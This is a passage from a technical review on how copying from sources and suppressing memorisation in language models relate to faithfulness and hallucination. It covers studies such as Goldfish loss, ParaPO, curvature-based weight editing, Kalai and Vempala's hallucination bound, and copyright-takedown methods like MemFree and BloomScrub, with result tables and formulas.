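Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, built a comparison that takes copying into account. They divided a set of training summaries into four groups according to *coverage*, the percentage of a summary's words that come from the source. They then trained a separate copy of BART, an earlier and much smaller language model, on each group. For 200 articles, three people judged whether each model's summary was faithful. These are the results for Gigaword, where the task is to write a news headline from an article's first sentence:

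| Training summaries | Words taken from the source | Faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Most abstractive quarter | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Most extractive quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% |

Joining these four points gives the faithfulness to expect at any level of copying. Ladhak and colleagues call a system's advantage over this line its *effective faithfulness*:

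$$F_{\text{effective}} = F_{\text{system}} - F_{\text{line}}(\text{coverage of the system})$$

Loss Truncation, an existing method that discards training examples the model predicts very poorly, raised faithfulness from 83.3% for ordinary BART to 87.2%, but it also raised coverage from 76.1% to 79.6%. Training on more extractive summaries would be expected to give about 87.8% faithfulness at that coverage, so Loss Truncation did slightly worse.

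A system can also do better than the line. Ladhak and colleagues trained a selector to choose, from the four models' summaries, the most abstractive one that seemed faithful. On Gigaword, the chosen summaries copied 64.6% of their words and were faithful 84.2% of the time, about 2.5 points above the line. They copied much less than ordinary BART's summaries and were slightly more faithful. When the researchers used the human judgements to make the same choice, 98.0% of the summaries were faithful and 63.6% of their words were copied. At least one of the four models had therefore written a faithful summary for nearly every article, often not the one that copied most, but the selector could not always identify it.

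The four BART models had learned from different examples, however, and the more abstractive examples may also have contained more unsupported details. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, avoided this by changing how much a single trained model copied as it wrote. Each time a summary contained a run of *L* consecutive words from the source, they multiplied its probability by

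$$\lambda_h(L)=2^{-L^2/h^2}$$

When *h* is 4, copying four consecutive words halves the summary's probability, and copying eight divides it by 16. Two separate four-word runs divide it only by 4, so the formula mainly penalises long quotations. A smaller *h* strengthens the penalty, and inverting the formula rewards copying.

Human judges then assessed 10,200 summaries. The table compares two versions of BART, one trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles with bullet-point summaries and the other on XSum, a set of BBC articles in which the first sentence serves as the summary of the rest. The abstractiveness score runs from 0% to 100% and combines several measures of overlap with the source.

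| Setting | CNN/Daily Mail: abstractive | CNN/Daily Mail: faithful | XSum: abstractive | XSum: faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for copying (*h* = 2) | 9.7% | 94.8% | 74.5% | 51.7% |
| No change | 17.6% | 91.2% | 80.8% | 45.3% |
| Mild penalty (*h* = 4) | 43.5% | 87.0% | 84.0% | 43.7% |
| Strong penalty (*h* = 2) | 70.8% | 76.7% | 88.3% | 40.7% |

Within each model, summaries that copied less from the source were less faithful to it. One example came from an article about a panda cub that made its first public appearance on a Wednesday, in a five-minute live stream. Two summaries that copied more got this right. In the most abstractive summary, the cub was born on Wednesday, in a live-streamed birth that lasted five minutes.

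This is good evidence that avoiding the source's wording can cause errors, since the model and the articles stayed the same. But the penalty also pushed the model towards words to which it gave a lower probability, which may have caused some of the errors. A model that is good at paraphrasing might make fewer errors when avoiding the source's wording.

The training data made an even bigger difference. Dreyer and colleagues fitted a straight line to each model's results and estimated that, at 50% abstractiveness, the CNN/Daily Mail model was faithful 84.4% of the time and the XSum model 56.7%. XSum's reference summaries are the opening sentences of BBC articles, which often contain details that the rest of the article doesn't mention. Ladhak and colleagues cite a finding that nearly 77% of these summaries contain unsupported information. A model trained on them learns to add unsupported details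 too.

A comparison of two other models supports this explanation. Both learned from the same collection of news articles and summaries, but one received only the first 500 words of each article and the other the first 800. The training summaries still mentioned details from the missing text. At 50% abstractiveness, the 500-word model was faithful 64.4% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the 800-word model.

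### Do newer models still lose accuracy when they paraphrase?

The link is weaker in later models, at least when they choose their own wording. For *UniSumEval* (2024), human judges assessed nine models' 2,025 summaries of documents chosen because they tended to provoke hallucinations. The correlation between abstractiveness and faithfulness was −0.24 for the small models BART and Flan-T5, and −0.14 for four open language models, including Llama 2. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1, it was 0.05, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

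Even the strongest of these correlations accounts for only about 6% of the variation in faithfulness. On average, 96% to 98% of the sentences in the three commercial models' summaries were faithful, so a small effect of paraphrasing would be hard to detect in their results. Still, these models could rephrase a document with errors in only a few sentences out of a hundred.

Later results are mixed. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, Yuan and Zhang (2025) tested GPT-4.1 with a plain instruction and eight more elaborate prompting strategies, as well as three reasoning models (o1, o3 and GPT-5), which work through a problem before they answer. The strategies that produced the most abstractive summaries had the lowest faithfulness scores. The reasoning models copied relatively heavily and were the most faithful.

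This comparison used averages for only five groups of systems, and software did the scoring. Ladhak and colleagues had found that automatic measures of faithfulness tend to give higher scores to systems that copy more, so Yuan and Zhang also had people rate five of the systems. GPT-5 scored 4.42 out of 5 for faithfulness. GPT-4.1 scored 3.98 when it had to pick out important sentences before writing its summary, so starting from copied sentences evidently doesn't guarantee a faithful result.

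In one of their examples, a model introduced an error while condensing an article on cutting vegetables. The article recommended pieces two to three inches long for cooking, but said that pieces for eating raw could be longer. GPT-4.1 summarised the article in parts, combined the results, and gave two to three inches as the length for all the pieces. The measurement matched the source, but the summary left out that it applied only to pieces for cooking. A summary that copied the measurement word for word could make the same mistake.

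For some open models, a little extra copying still helps. *BLooP* (2026) describes a method that makes a model more likely to use pairs of adjacent words from the source as it writes. Annotators who compared summaries with and without it preferred the *BLooP* version for faithfulness in 18% of cases and the ordinary version in 8%, with no preference in the other 74%. The method had no significant effect on how informative or readable the summaries were.

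### Copying from a source that is wrong

The summarisation results are about faithfulness to the source, and a method that improves faithfulness can make answers less true when the source is false. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions by reusing the wording of a supplied text. They had noticed, on one set of 839 questions, that models that copied more from the supplied text made fewer claims that it didn't support. That comparison involved only six models, so it has the same weakness as de Wynter and colleagues' comparison of whole models.

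Their training experiment is more informative. They generated answers with different amounts of copying and removed those that did poorly on automatic tests of faithfulness, relevance and fluency. They then used preference tuning, with only 365 training examples, to make the model favour the best high-copying answer.

They then tested the models on FaithEval, using questions whose supplied text contradicts common knowledge. An answer counts as correct if it follows the text, so a higher score means the model gave more false answers. After the training, Llama 3 8B scored 92.8%, compared with 80.2% for the best competing method.

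Copying may not fully explain that score. When the correct answer to a training question was available, Long and colleagues added it to the end of the preferred response and added wrong answers to other high-copying responses. The training therefore taught the model to find the correct answer in the text as well as to reuse the text's wording.

Long and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity before and after training. The tuned models represented the supplied text in much the same way as before, but relied less on information they had already learned. This change helps when the text is a current medical guideline and that information is out of date, but it makes the model more likely to repeat an error in the text when the learned information is correct.

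## Does a model that memorises less also know less?

A model that quotes less may still have the same text memorised. Developers can also stop a model from memorising text during training, or remove memorised text from its weights (the learned numbers that determine its output). ParaPO and most unlearning methods train a finished model on examples of text it should not reproduce, while the methods in this section reduce memorisation in general. If a model stores its facts only as parts of memorised passages, these methods should also reduce what it knows.

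### Leaving gaps in the training text

In *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024) introduced the Goldfish loss, which ignores a fixed fraction of the tokens, 1/*k*, when it adds up the penalties in pretraining:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i=1}^{T}G_i\,\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the text, *G*ᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |*G*| is the number of tokens that count. With every fourth token skipped, the end of the first sentence of Harry Potter looks like this, with the skipped tokens in bold:

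> were proud **to** say that they **were** perfectly normal, **thank** you very much**.**

The model still receives "thank" as input when it learns to predict "you", but nothing in this sentence teaches it to produce "thank" at that point. When it writes, it has to predict each skipped token from what it has learned elsewhere. A wrong prediction makes its text diverge from the passage it trained on.

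Hans and colleagues trained two copies of Llama 2 7B on the first chapter 100 times and prompted them with the sentence up to "thank". The ordinary copy continued with the book's text. The Goldfish copy wrote "you", ended the sentence and made up a new one about horrible families in the press. It first departed from the book where the next word was "very", which was not a skipped token. This is unusual, since 92.5% of first departures in a larger test with the same spacing came at a skipped token.

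The gaps matter more in longer passages. Suppose a model gives each token it trained on a probability of 99.9% and each skipped token 95%. If the loss skips one token in three, the chance of reproducing *n* tokens exactly is

$$0.999^{2n/3}\times 0.95^{n/3}$$

The chance of reproducing 256 tokens is about 1%, compared with 77% after ordinary training. The chance for 16 tokens is still 75%, compared with 98%. A name or a date is only a few tokens long, so the gaps do much less to prevent a model from producing it.

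The loss also has to skip the same tokens whenever a passage recurs, because otherwise the model would eventually train on all of them. Hans and colleagues therefore use the 13 tokens before each token to determine whether the loss skips it. The loss then always skips the same tokens in exact copies of a passage, but skips different ones when the wording differs.

This helps a model to learn a fact without learning a passage. Suppose a fact depends on a single token, and the model reads it in *m* different wordings. The chance that the loss skips that token every time is

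$$\left(\frac{1}{k}\right)^{m}$$

When *k* is 4, the chance that the token stating a fact is skipped in every wording is 25% for one wording but only 0.1% for five. A model may therefore never be trained on a fact that appears in just one wording, no matter how many copies of the document there are. Hans and colleagues mention a similar risk for common names. If the preceding seven tokens alone determined whether a token was skipped, a model might never learn to finish "the Los Angeles Department of Water and" with "Power".

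### What Goldfish models still learn

In the most extreme test, Hans and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 100 Wikipedia articles, repeating each one 100 times. The model memorised 84 of the articles word for word after ordinary training, and none after training with the Goldfish loss at *k* = 4.

The researchers also used BERTScore, an automatic measure, to compare the meaning of each model's continuations with that of the original text. The Goldfish model scored 75%, compared with 97% after ordinary training and 5% for a model that had not trained on the articles. They conclude that the Goldfish model kept the knowledge but not the wording. The score is good evidence that the model learned what the articles were about, but not that it got the details right, because a continuation with a wrong date could still score well.

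A more realistic test used models with about one billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens of web text that included 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times each. A control model was trained without these passages. The ordinary, Goldfish and control models scored about the same on most standard tests. The exception was BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, where training on the Wikipedia passages helped the Goldfish models as much as the ordinary one. But each BoolQ question comes with a Wikipedia passage, so the models may have become better at reading Wikipedia without remembering more facts from it.

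The clearest drawback was extra training. Because training skipped a quarter of the tokens, a model had to process 26.7 billion tokens to train on 20 billion. Once Hans and colleagues allowed for this, Goldfish models predicted new text about as well as ordinary ones.

Xu and colleagues later compared the two losses in models with one, three and eight billion parameters, with the Goldfish loss skipping only 2% of tokens. They measured recall with Rouge-L, the share of a passage that a model reproduces in the right order, with gaps allowed. Unrelated texts score about 0.18. After 128 exposures, the ordinary 8B model scored above 0.95 on most passages, while the Goldfish models stayed below 0.4.

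The Goldfish models did not know noticeably less than models trained without the Goldfish loss. On ARC-Easy, a set of simple school science questions, the 8B model scored 76.9% with the loss and 76.0% without it. The smaller models did slightly worse with it, at 71.8% against 73.7% for 3B and 67.7% against 68.1% for 1B. Xu and colleagues also used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, but every model scored between 23% and 27%. Guessing among the four options gives 25%, so MMLU can't be used here to measure any loss of knowledge.

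They also prevented recitation without skipping any tokens, by replacing the first 4,000 tokens of each test passage with text from other books. The repeated part then no longer came near the beginning, where cues for recall are strongest. After 128 exposures, the 8B model's Rouge-L score on the repeated part was 0.18, the same as for unrelated texts. But its perplexity on the true continuation, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, had fallen from 82 after one exposure to 3.6. The model had learned a lot from these passages without being able to recite them, though some of what it learned may have been the style and vocabulary of old books, since the passages came from them.

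### Apertus

The largest test of the Goldfish loss is Apertus, a pair of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters from a group of Swiss institutions. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) trained both on 15 trillion tokens, skipping 2% of them (*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*).

The researchers planted passages from old books in the training data, repeating some up to 128 times. The 70B model scored 0.188 on Rouge-L for the passages it had seen most often and 0.178 for passages they had not planted. The model's most probable continuations were often repetitive, which could have hidden some recall, but the scores stayed just as low when the researchers sampled more varied text.

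The model could still quote 22 of the 10,672 planted passages. All 22 came from famous works, such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution, which also appear many times on the web. Web copies often break lines in different places, which changes the tokens and which of them the loss skips. A token skipped in one copy therefore counted in another, so slight differences between copies can restore a model's ability to quote a passage.

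It is harder to tell whether the Goldfish loss reduced Apertus's knowledge. The table compares Apertus with other models on MMLU and the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

| Model | MMLU, before post-training | MMLU, after | TruthfulQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 61.6% | 60.9% | 56.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 60.5% | 60.0% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4% | 72.4% | 55.1% |
| Apertus 70B | 65.2% | 69.6% | 61.2% |
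| OLMo 2 32B | 71.9% | 77.9% | 73.2% |

Apertus 8B scores about as well as OLMo 2 7B, while Apertus 70B falls behind a model less than half its size. But the models differ in much more than the Goldfish loss. About 40% of Apertus's training data is not in English, and its developers excluded websites that had opted out of AI crawling. They also suspect that the 70B model's learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, was too low. Post-training and the format of the test also affect scores. Apertus 8B was about 2 points behind Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU before post-training and more than 11 points behind afterwards. Apertus used the Goldfish loss only in pretraining, so the loss cannot easily explain why the gap grew.

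A fair test would require training Apertus twice on the same data, once with each loss, and asking questions that a model can decline to answer. On a multiple-choice test, a model that doesn't know the answer still picks an option, so neither score is a hallucination rate. Hernández-Cano and colleagues warn that Apertus may still hallucinate.

### Removing memorised text from a finished model

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, edited the weights of a finished model, OLMo 2 7B, without telling the method which passages to remove. They relied on curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when someone nudges the weights in a particular direction. If many texts depend on that direction, the nudge makes predictions worse for all of them, and the average curvature is high. If only one memorised passage depends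 on it, the loss jumps for that passage but barely changes for the rest, so the average curvature is low. The edit removes these low-curvature directions in four steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model. For each weight matrix (a grid of weights), record what goes in and how the loss would respond to changes in what comes out.
2. Use these records to split the matrix into components and rank them by average curvature.
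3. Keep the highest-ranked components until they account for 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero.
4. Rebuild the matrix from the components that remain.

In symbols, the edited matrix is

$$W_{\text{edited}}=\sum_{(i,j)\in S} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top}$$

where each $u_i v_j^{\top}$ is a component, $C_{ij}$ is its strength in the original matrix, and *S* is the set of components to keep. If a matrix had four components with curvature scores of 50, 20, 20 and 10, the method would keep the first two, which together make up 70% of the total.

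Merullo and colleagues edited three of the model's 32 layers. Its recall of memorised training passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, and its recall of historical quotations fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The edit had therefore removed most of the model's ability to quote correctly on request as well. This table shows how much of its original performance the model kept on other tasks:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
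|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mainly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edited model could still use facts from a supplied text, but it was worse at recalling facts from memory, especially rare ones. Accuracy on questions about who runs a company fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, barely changed. The ranking of facts from rare to common is approximate because it came from an earlier OLMo model with different training data.

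These figures count correct answers, so they don't show whether the model replaced the answers it lost with false ones or declined to answer. In one arithmetic example, its reasoning about three flocks of sheep matched the original model's, but it then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. This is a calculation error, so it doesn't show what the model does when it has lost a fact.

### Why the edit costs more than the Goldfish loss

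The edit shows that removing memorised text can also remove facts, but it does not show that the model had stored those facts as memorised wording. The method removes whatever only a few texts depend on, which includes memorised passages but also rare facts, however they are worded. The damage to arithmetic supports this interpretation, because the rules of addition do not depend on the wording of any passage. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they can only speculate about why some tasks suffer more than others.

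Whether memorisation is reduced during or after training also matters. If the Goldfish loss skips the important word in one sentence, the model can still learn the fact from another. Merullo and colleagues edited a finished model and did not train it further, so it could not relearn what it had lost.

Different tests may explain part of the contrast. Hans et al. and Xu et al. mostly tested reading, common sense and school science, which depend little on rare facts. Merullo et al. asked closed-book questions about particular people and companies. The Goldfish loss might also make a model lose some rare facts without lowering its scores much. Asking the ordinary and Goldfish 8B models who runs various companies would test this better.

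### Facts that appear only once

Models can get rare facts wrong even when nobody tries to reduce memorisation. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a lower limit on how often certain models make false statements. The limit applies to arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, which a model can't work out from general rules.

Suppose a model trains on posts about people's lunches, and 20% of the posts report a lunch that no other post mentions. The Good–Turing estimate from statistics implies that about 20% of future posts will report lunches that are missing from the training data. A model that predicts such posts well must therefore give about 20% of its probability to lunches it has never seen. It cannot distinguish the real ones from the false ones, and far more of them are false. When the model writes posts, about 20% will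 therefore report unseen lunches, and nearly all of those reports will be false.

The argument depends on calibration. A model is calibrated if, among statements to which it gives the same probability, that probability matches how often they occur on average in real text. Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound is

$$H \;\geq\; \widehat{MF}-\text{Mis}-\frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta}-\sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

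*H* is the share of the model's output that contains a false fact, and *n* is the number of training documents, each with at most one fact. $\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by *n*. Mis measures how miscalibrated the model is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Plausible falsehoods outnumber facts by a factor of at least $e^{s}$. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

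For example, if 200,000 of a million documents contain a fact that appears nowhere else, $\widehat{MF}$ is 0.2. If Mis is 0.03, *s* is 20 and δ is 0.01, the third term is negligible and the last is about 0.006, so the model must hallucinate in at least 16.4% of its output.

The theorem assumes error-free training data and applies to a model that writes without a prompt. It doesn't make hallucination inevitable for every model or every kind of fact. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate facts that appear several times in the training data, or results it can calculate. They point out that post-training can reduce hallucination by making a model less calibrated. *Innovation* (2026) separates two consequences of the theorem. If a large enough share of facts is missing from the training data, a calibrated model must hallucinate, and its hallucination rate will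 roughly equal that share.

The bound depends on how often each fact appears in the training data, whatever the wording. Five accounts of the same lunch in different words count as five appearances, just as five identical copies would. A model could therefore avoid this source of hallucination without memorising any sentences, as long as its training data contained enough different accounts of each fact.

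### Repeating some of the training examples

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory in experiments where they controlled how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film facts. Each fact listed an actor, a co-star, a film, and the film's director, genre and year. The models hallucinated almost nothing when no facts appeared exactly once, but about half of their output was false when every fact did.

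Miao and Kearns then repeated a small part of the training data. This made the models overconfident about the repeated facts, and therefore less calibrated, while the share of once-seen facts in the original sample stayed the same. When they did the same with language models trained on short biographies, repeating as little as 5% of the examples reduced hallucination by up to 40%. The reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations.

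The bound allows this. In the example with a million documents, raising Mis from 0.03 to 0.12 lowers the minimum hallucination rate from 16.4% to 7.4%. A lower minimum doesn't guarantee that a model will hallucinate less, and overconfidence in false statements would not reduce hallucination. The repetition worked because it moved probability towards facts from the training data, which were true.

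The repetition had to be uneven. In the simple models, repeating every example equally would leave the proportions, and so the predictions, unchanged.

The models hallucinated less, but their accuracy when completing a prompt stayed about the same, so they had not learned more facts. A model that can write about anything can avoid errors by returning to facts it has learned well. It has no choice of topic when a user asks about a particular obscure person, so a lower hallucination rate in free writing may not carry over to answering questions.

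### Should developers remove duplicates?

Developers usually remove duplicate documents from training data, partly because repetition leads to memorisation. Xu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which removing duplicates greatly reduced memorisation without hurting performance on standard tests. Miao and Kearns argue that removing them everywhere may be a mistake, since repetition can also reduce hallucination.

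A small example shows the conflict. Suppose ten documents cover five facts. Four are identical copies of a page about fact A, three are different articles about fact B, and facts C, D and E have one document each. Three facts appear only once, so $\widehat{MF}$ is 3/10, or 30%. Removing the extra copies leaves seven documents and four facts that appear only once, because A is now one of them, so $\widehat{MF}$ rises to 4/7, or 57%.

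This doesn't prove that removing duplicates increases hallucination. The theorem treats every document as an independent sample of the text the model is trained to predict. Four copies of a page are not independent, and removing the duplicates changes what the model is trained to predict. Miao and Kearns also repeated true facts chosen for the experiment, whereas duplicates on the web include licences, advertisements and popular errors.

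Developers could remove identical copies but keep articles that state the same fact in different words. In the example, this would keep all three articles about B. It would not help with A, which has only one wording, unless someone wrote new accounts of it.

The Goldfish loss can prevent recitation even when documents repeat many times. A developer who used it could keep the copies of A, or repeat selected pages as Miao and Kearns did, with much less risk that the model would recite them. But the loss skips the same words in every identical copy, so if one of those words states the fact, more copies won't help the model learn it.

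## Does stopping a finished model from copying make it fabricate more?

A model that can no longer write a memorised sentence might put the same fact in new words, make up a different fact, or omit the fact. The outcome depends partly on what replaces the memorised sentence, which differs a lot between methods for suppressing copying.

### Training a model to prefer paraphrases

To find memorised passages for ParaPO, Chen and colleagues took a million web documents, gave the model the first 64 tokens of each and had it write the next 32. They kept the 16,000 passages it continued most accurately. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, then paraphrased each passage, and they trained the smaller model to prefer the paraphrases.

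The researchers tested copying on passages outside the training set. For web pages and books, they counted how often the model reproduced more than half of the true continuation in the right order. For creative writing, they measured the share of 11-word runs in the model's stories, poems and speeches that also occur in the Pile. They also asked the model for the openings of out-of-copyright books and poems, and counted an answer as correct if it matched more than half of the first 50 words. All the figures below are percentages.

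| | Llama 3.1 8B | With ParaPO | Qwen 2.5 7B | With ParaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying from web pages | 33.4 | 21.6 | 35.3 | 29.5 |
| Copying from books | 15.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Copying in creative writing | 17.3 | 12.9 | 15.1 | 10.2 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 64.0 | 61.2 | 71.9 | 70.8 |
| Mathematics | 58.0 | 53.5 | 83.5 | 86.5 |
| Reasoning | 63.3 | 59.8 | 67.1 | 68.3 |
| Quotation recall | 26.5 | 1.5 | 31.0 | 12.5 |

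Llama's knowledge score fell by 2.8 points, but its mathematics and reasoning scores fell by more. This looks like mild general damage rather than a specific loss of facts. Qwen lost about one point on MMLU and improved on the other two tests.

Quotation recall fell far more, and this is where hallucination is a risk. The training rewards paraphrases, so a model asked for a book's opening may give a reworded version. If it presents that version as the author's text, it is misquoting, even if every detail of the story is right. The recall score counts only successes, so it doesn't show how often the model misquoted rather than declined.

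When Chen and colleagues used random web passages instead of memorised ones, Llama's copying from books fell only to 12.6%, while its MMLU score stayed at 63.7%. ParaPO mainly lowered the probability of text that had previously been very predictable to the model.

ParaPO also reduced long copied runs much more than short ones. In speeches written by Tulu 3 8B, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, the share of 11-word runs found in the Pile fell from 16.8% to 10.6%, while the share of five-word runs stayed at 98.4%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model still starts to reproduce a memorised passage but diverges from it partway through. If it diverges just before a name or a date, it could get the fact wrong, and these measures would not detect the error.

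### The same model with copying switched on and off

Ordinary instruction tuning had already reduced Tulu's copying and raised its test scores before Chen and colleagues applied ParaPO. Tulu copied less than its base model from web pages (19.9% against 33.4%) and in creative writing (8.7% against 17.3%). It averaged 73.9% on knowledge and reasoning tests, against 61.8% for the base model, and its quotation recall was slightly higher, at 28.0%. The higher test scores don't prove that Tulu learned new facts, because instruction tuning also teaches a model to answer in the format a test requires.

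Chen and colleagues then trained a version of Tulu that let users switch copying on or off through the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message. The prompt read either "Copying: Yes" or "Copying: No", and training rewarded the original text under "Yes" and the paraphrase under "No". They also mixed in ordinary preference data to protect the model's other abilities.

| | Original Tulu | Copying allowed | Copying forbidden |
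|---|---|---|---|
| Copying from web pages | 19.9 | 16.1 | 7.6 |
| Copying in creative writing | 8.7 | 8.6 | 6.3 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 73.9 | 72.7 | 72.5 |
| Open-ended answers (AlpacaEval 2) | 32.8 | 34.8 | 23.9 |
| Quotation recall | 28.0 | 27.5 | 10.5 |

The last two columns show results from the same weights, so the model has the same facts and memorised text in both. Forbidding copying lowered its knowledge and reasoning score by only 0.2 points. This is the best evidence here that a model can avoid memorised wording and still answer test questions correctly.

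Open-ended answers got clearly worse, though. The score on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's responses to general requests over another model's, fell by almost 11 points. The answers might have become clumsier, less helpful or less accurate, but a single preference score can't distinguish between these.

The training was necessary for most of the effect. When Chen and colleagues only told the original Tulu not to reproduce text, copying in creative writing barely changed, from 8.7% to 8.4%, but recall of quotations that users wanted fell from 28.0% to 17.3%.

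### Can a model keep the facts in a text it must not reproduce?

General tests such as MMLU may miss the facts most at risk, which are those in the suppressed passages. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test called CoTaEval that checks them. It starts with a list of texts that a model must not reproduce. A good method for preventing copying should make the output less similar to those texts, preserve the model's knowledge (including the facts in the listed texts, which US copyright law doesn't protect) and avoid slowing the model down much.

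In one experiment, Wei and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on CNN news articles to make it memorise them, then compared eight ways of stopping it from reproducing them:

- A system prompt told the model not to reproduce protected text.
- MemFree, a filter, checked each token before the model wrote it. If the token would complete a run of words from a listed article, the filter substituted the next most probable token.
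- Reversed context-aware decoding (R-CAD) looked up the relevant article and made the words it supported less likely.
- Another method added random noise to the model's choice of words.
- Four unlearning methods changed the model's weights.

The table shows how often each method's output was less similar to the original than the output of another randomly chosen method. The two columns on news facts show the average overlap between the model's short answers and the correct ones.

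| Method | Less similar than a rival | Facts from listed articles | Facts from other articles | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 40.5 | 40.6 | 35.3 |
| System prompt | 54.1 | 33.4 | 33.0 | 34.0 |
| MemFree | 24.8 | 36.2 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| R-CAD | 41.7 | 40.5 | 40.6 | 35.3 |
| Random noise | 28.9 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 14.7 |
| Unlearning (four methods) | 30.3–66.2 | 16.9–28.3 | 15.9–25.8 | 15.8–33.1 |

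Unlearning cut the model's score on facts from the listed articles by 30% to 58%, but the model did just as badly on articles it was not meant to forget. Two of the methods also lowered its MMLU score to below 18%, while guessing gives 25%. A model that scores well below chance has probably stopped answering in a usable form, so these results are weak evidence about whether facts depend on wording.

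Unlearning doesn't always do this much damage. Chen and colleagues used two unlearning methods to stop Llama 3.1 8B from reproducing books, and its MMLU score changed by no more than 0.1 points. Wei and colleagues found that most unlearning methods are very sensitive to training settings, which could explain some of the difference.

MemFree caused smaller losses. In a second experiment, Wei and colleagues supplied the article with each question, as a search tool might. For Llama 2 70B Chat, the filter lowered the score from 59.5 to 51.4 on listed articles, but only from 62.4 to 60.1 on other articles. The 7B model showed the same pattern. Because the filter blocks only wording from the listed articles, the larger drop on those articles suggests that blocking the words sometimes keeps the model from stating the fact.

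R-CAD seems to cost nothing in the table, but only because it rarely found a matching article for these questions. When Wei and colleagues made sure that it did, the score fell from 40.5 to 5.7. The formula explains why. At a strength of 1, the new probability of a word *w* is proportional to

$$\frac{p_{\text{without article}}(w)^2}{p_{\text{with article}}(w)}$$

Suppose someone asks how old Steve Jobs was when he died. Without the article, the model gives "56" a probability of 60% and "57" a probability of 40%. The article says 56, so supplying it changes these probabilities to 95% and 5%. The formula then gives "57" a probability of about 89%, because the method penalises whatever the article makes more likely, which here is the correct answer.

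The system prompt made the model refuse more often, so its lower score on facts could come from refusals, false answers or both.

### What developers have told their products to do

Some of the system prompts that Wei and colleagues tested came from real products. Microsoft's Bing Chat had an instruction not to violate the copyright of books, news articles or song lyrics. The stricter prompt for DBRX, an open model, instructed it not to provide lyrics, poems or news articles, and to direct users to a website or shop instead. Directing users elsewhere gives the model an alternative to making something up, while the Bing instruction doesn't specify what to write instead.

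Other products filtered the output. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, could compare about 150 characters of suggested code with public code and hide any match. Wei and colleagues reported in 2024 that ChatGPT appeared to have a similar filter for some kinds of text, and that OpenAI had trained it to reject requests likely to infringe copyright. *Obliviate* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) reported that Anthropic was discussing agreements with copyright owners to prevent exact reproduction of their work. All these measures concern copying, so a model that followed them could still attribute an invented sentence to a real author.

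### Is it safer to rewrite a sentence than to block its words?

A filter such as MemFree has to act in the middle of a sentence. Suppose an article on the filter's list contains the sentence "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969", and the model has written everything except the year. If the filter blocks "1969", the most probable replacement may be a wrong year. A program that rewrites the finished sentence can change the wording and keep the date, as in "The Moon landing took place on 20 July 1969".

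Rewriting can also keep phrases that have no good substitute. One news article mentions the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, a name 62 characters long. A filter that blocks every match prevents the model from writing that name, while a rewriter can keep it and change the rest.

*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with a system called BloomScrub. It compares a model's finished response with a compressed index of every 25-character string in the protected texts. If it finds a long quotation, it prompts a second model to paraphrase the response and completely reword that quotation. It repeats this up to five times, and can refuse to answer if a long quotation remains.

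The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 28,000 *New York Times* articles and another on 10,000 CNN articles, then gave each copy the openings of articles to continue. About 20% of the continuations generated without any protection contained a quotation longer than 100 characters. BloomScrub removed almost all of these.

Unlike most studies of suppression, this one also tried to measure fabrication in ordinary prose. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, compared each continuation with the article's real text and scored it from 1 (many fabrications) to 5 (none). The table also shows scores for short factual questions.

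| Method | Freedom from fabrication, NYT | Freedom from fabrication, CNN | Short answers, NYT | Short answers, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 2.9 | 47.9 | 27.7 |
| System prompt | 2.3 | 2.7 | 44.2 | 27.4 |
| MemFree | 2.2 | 2.8 | 45.0 | 25.8 |
| R-CAD | 1.8 | 2.2 | 47.9 | 27.7 |
| BloomScrub | 2.1 | 2.5 | 47.8 | 27.7 |

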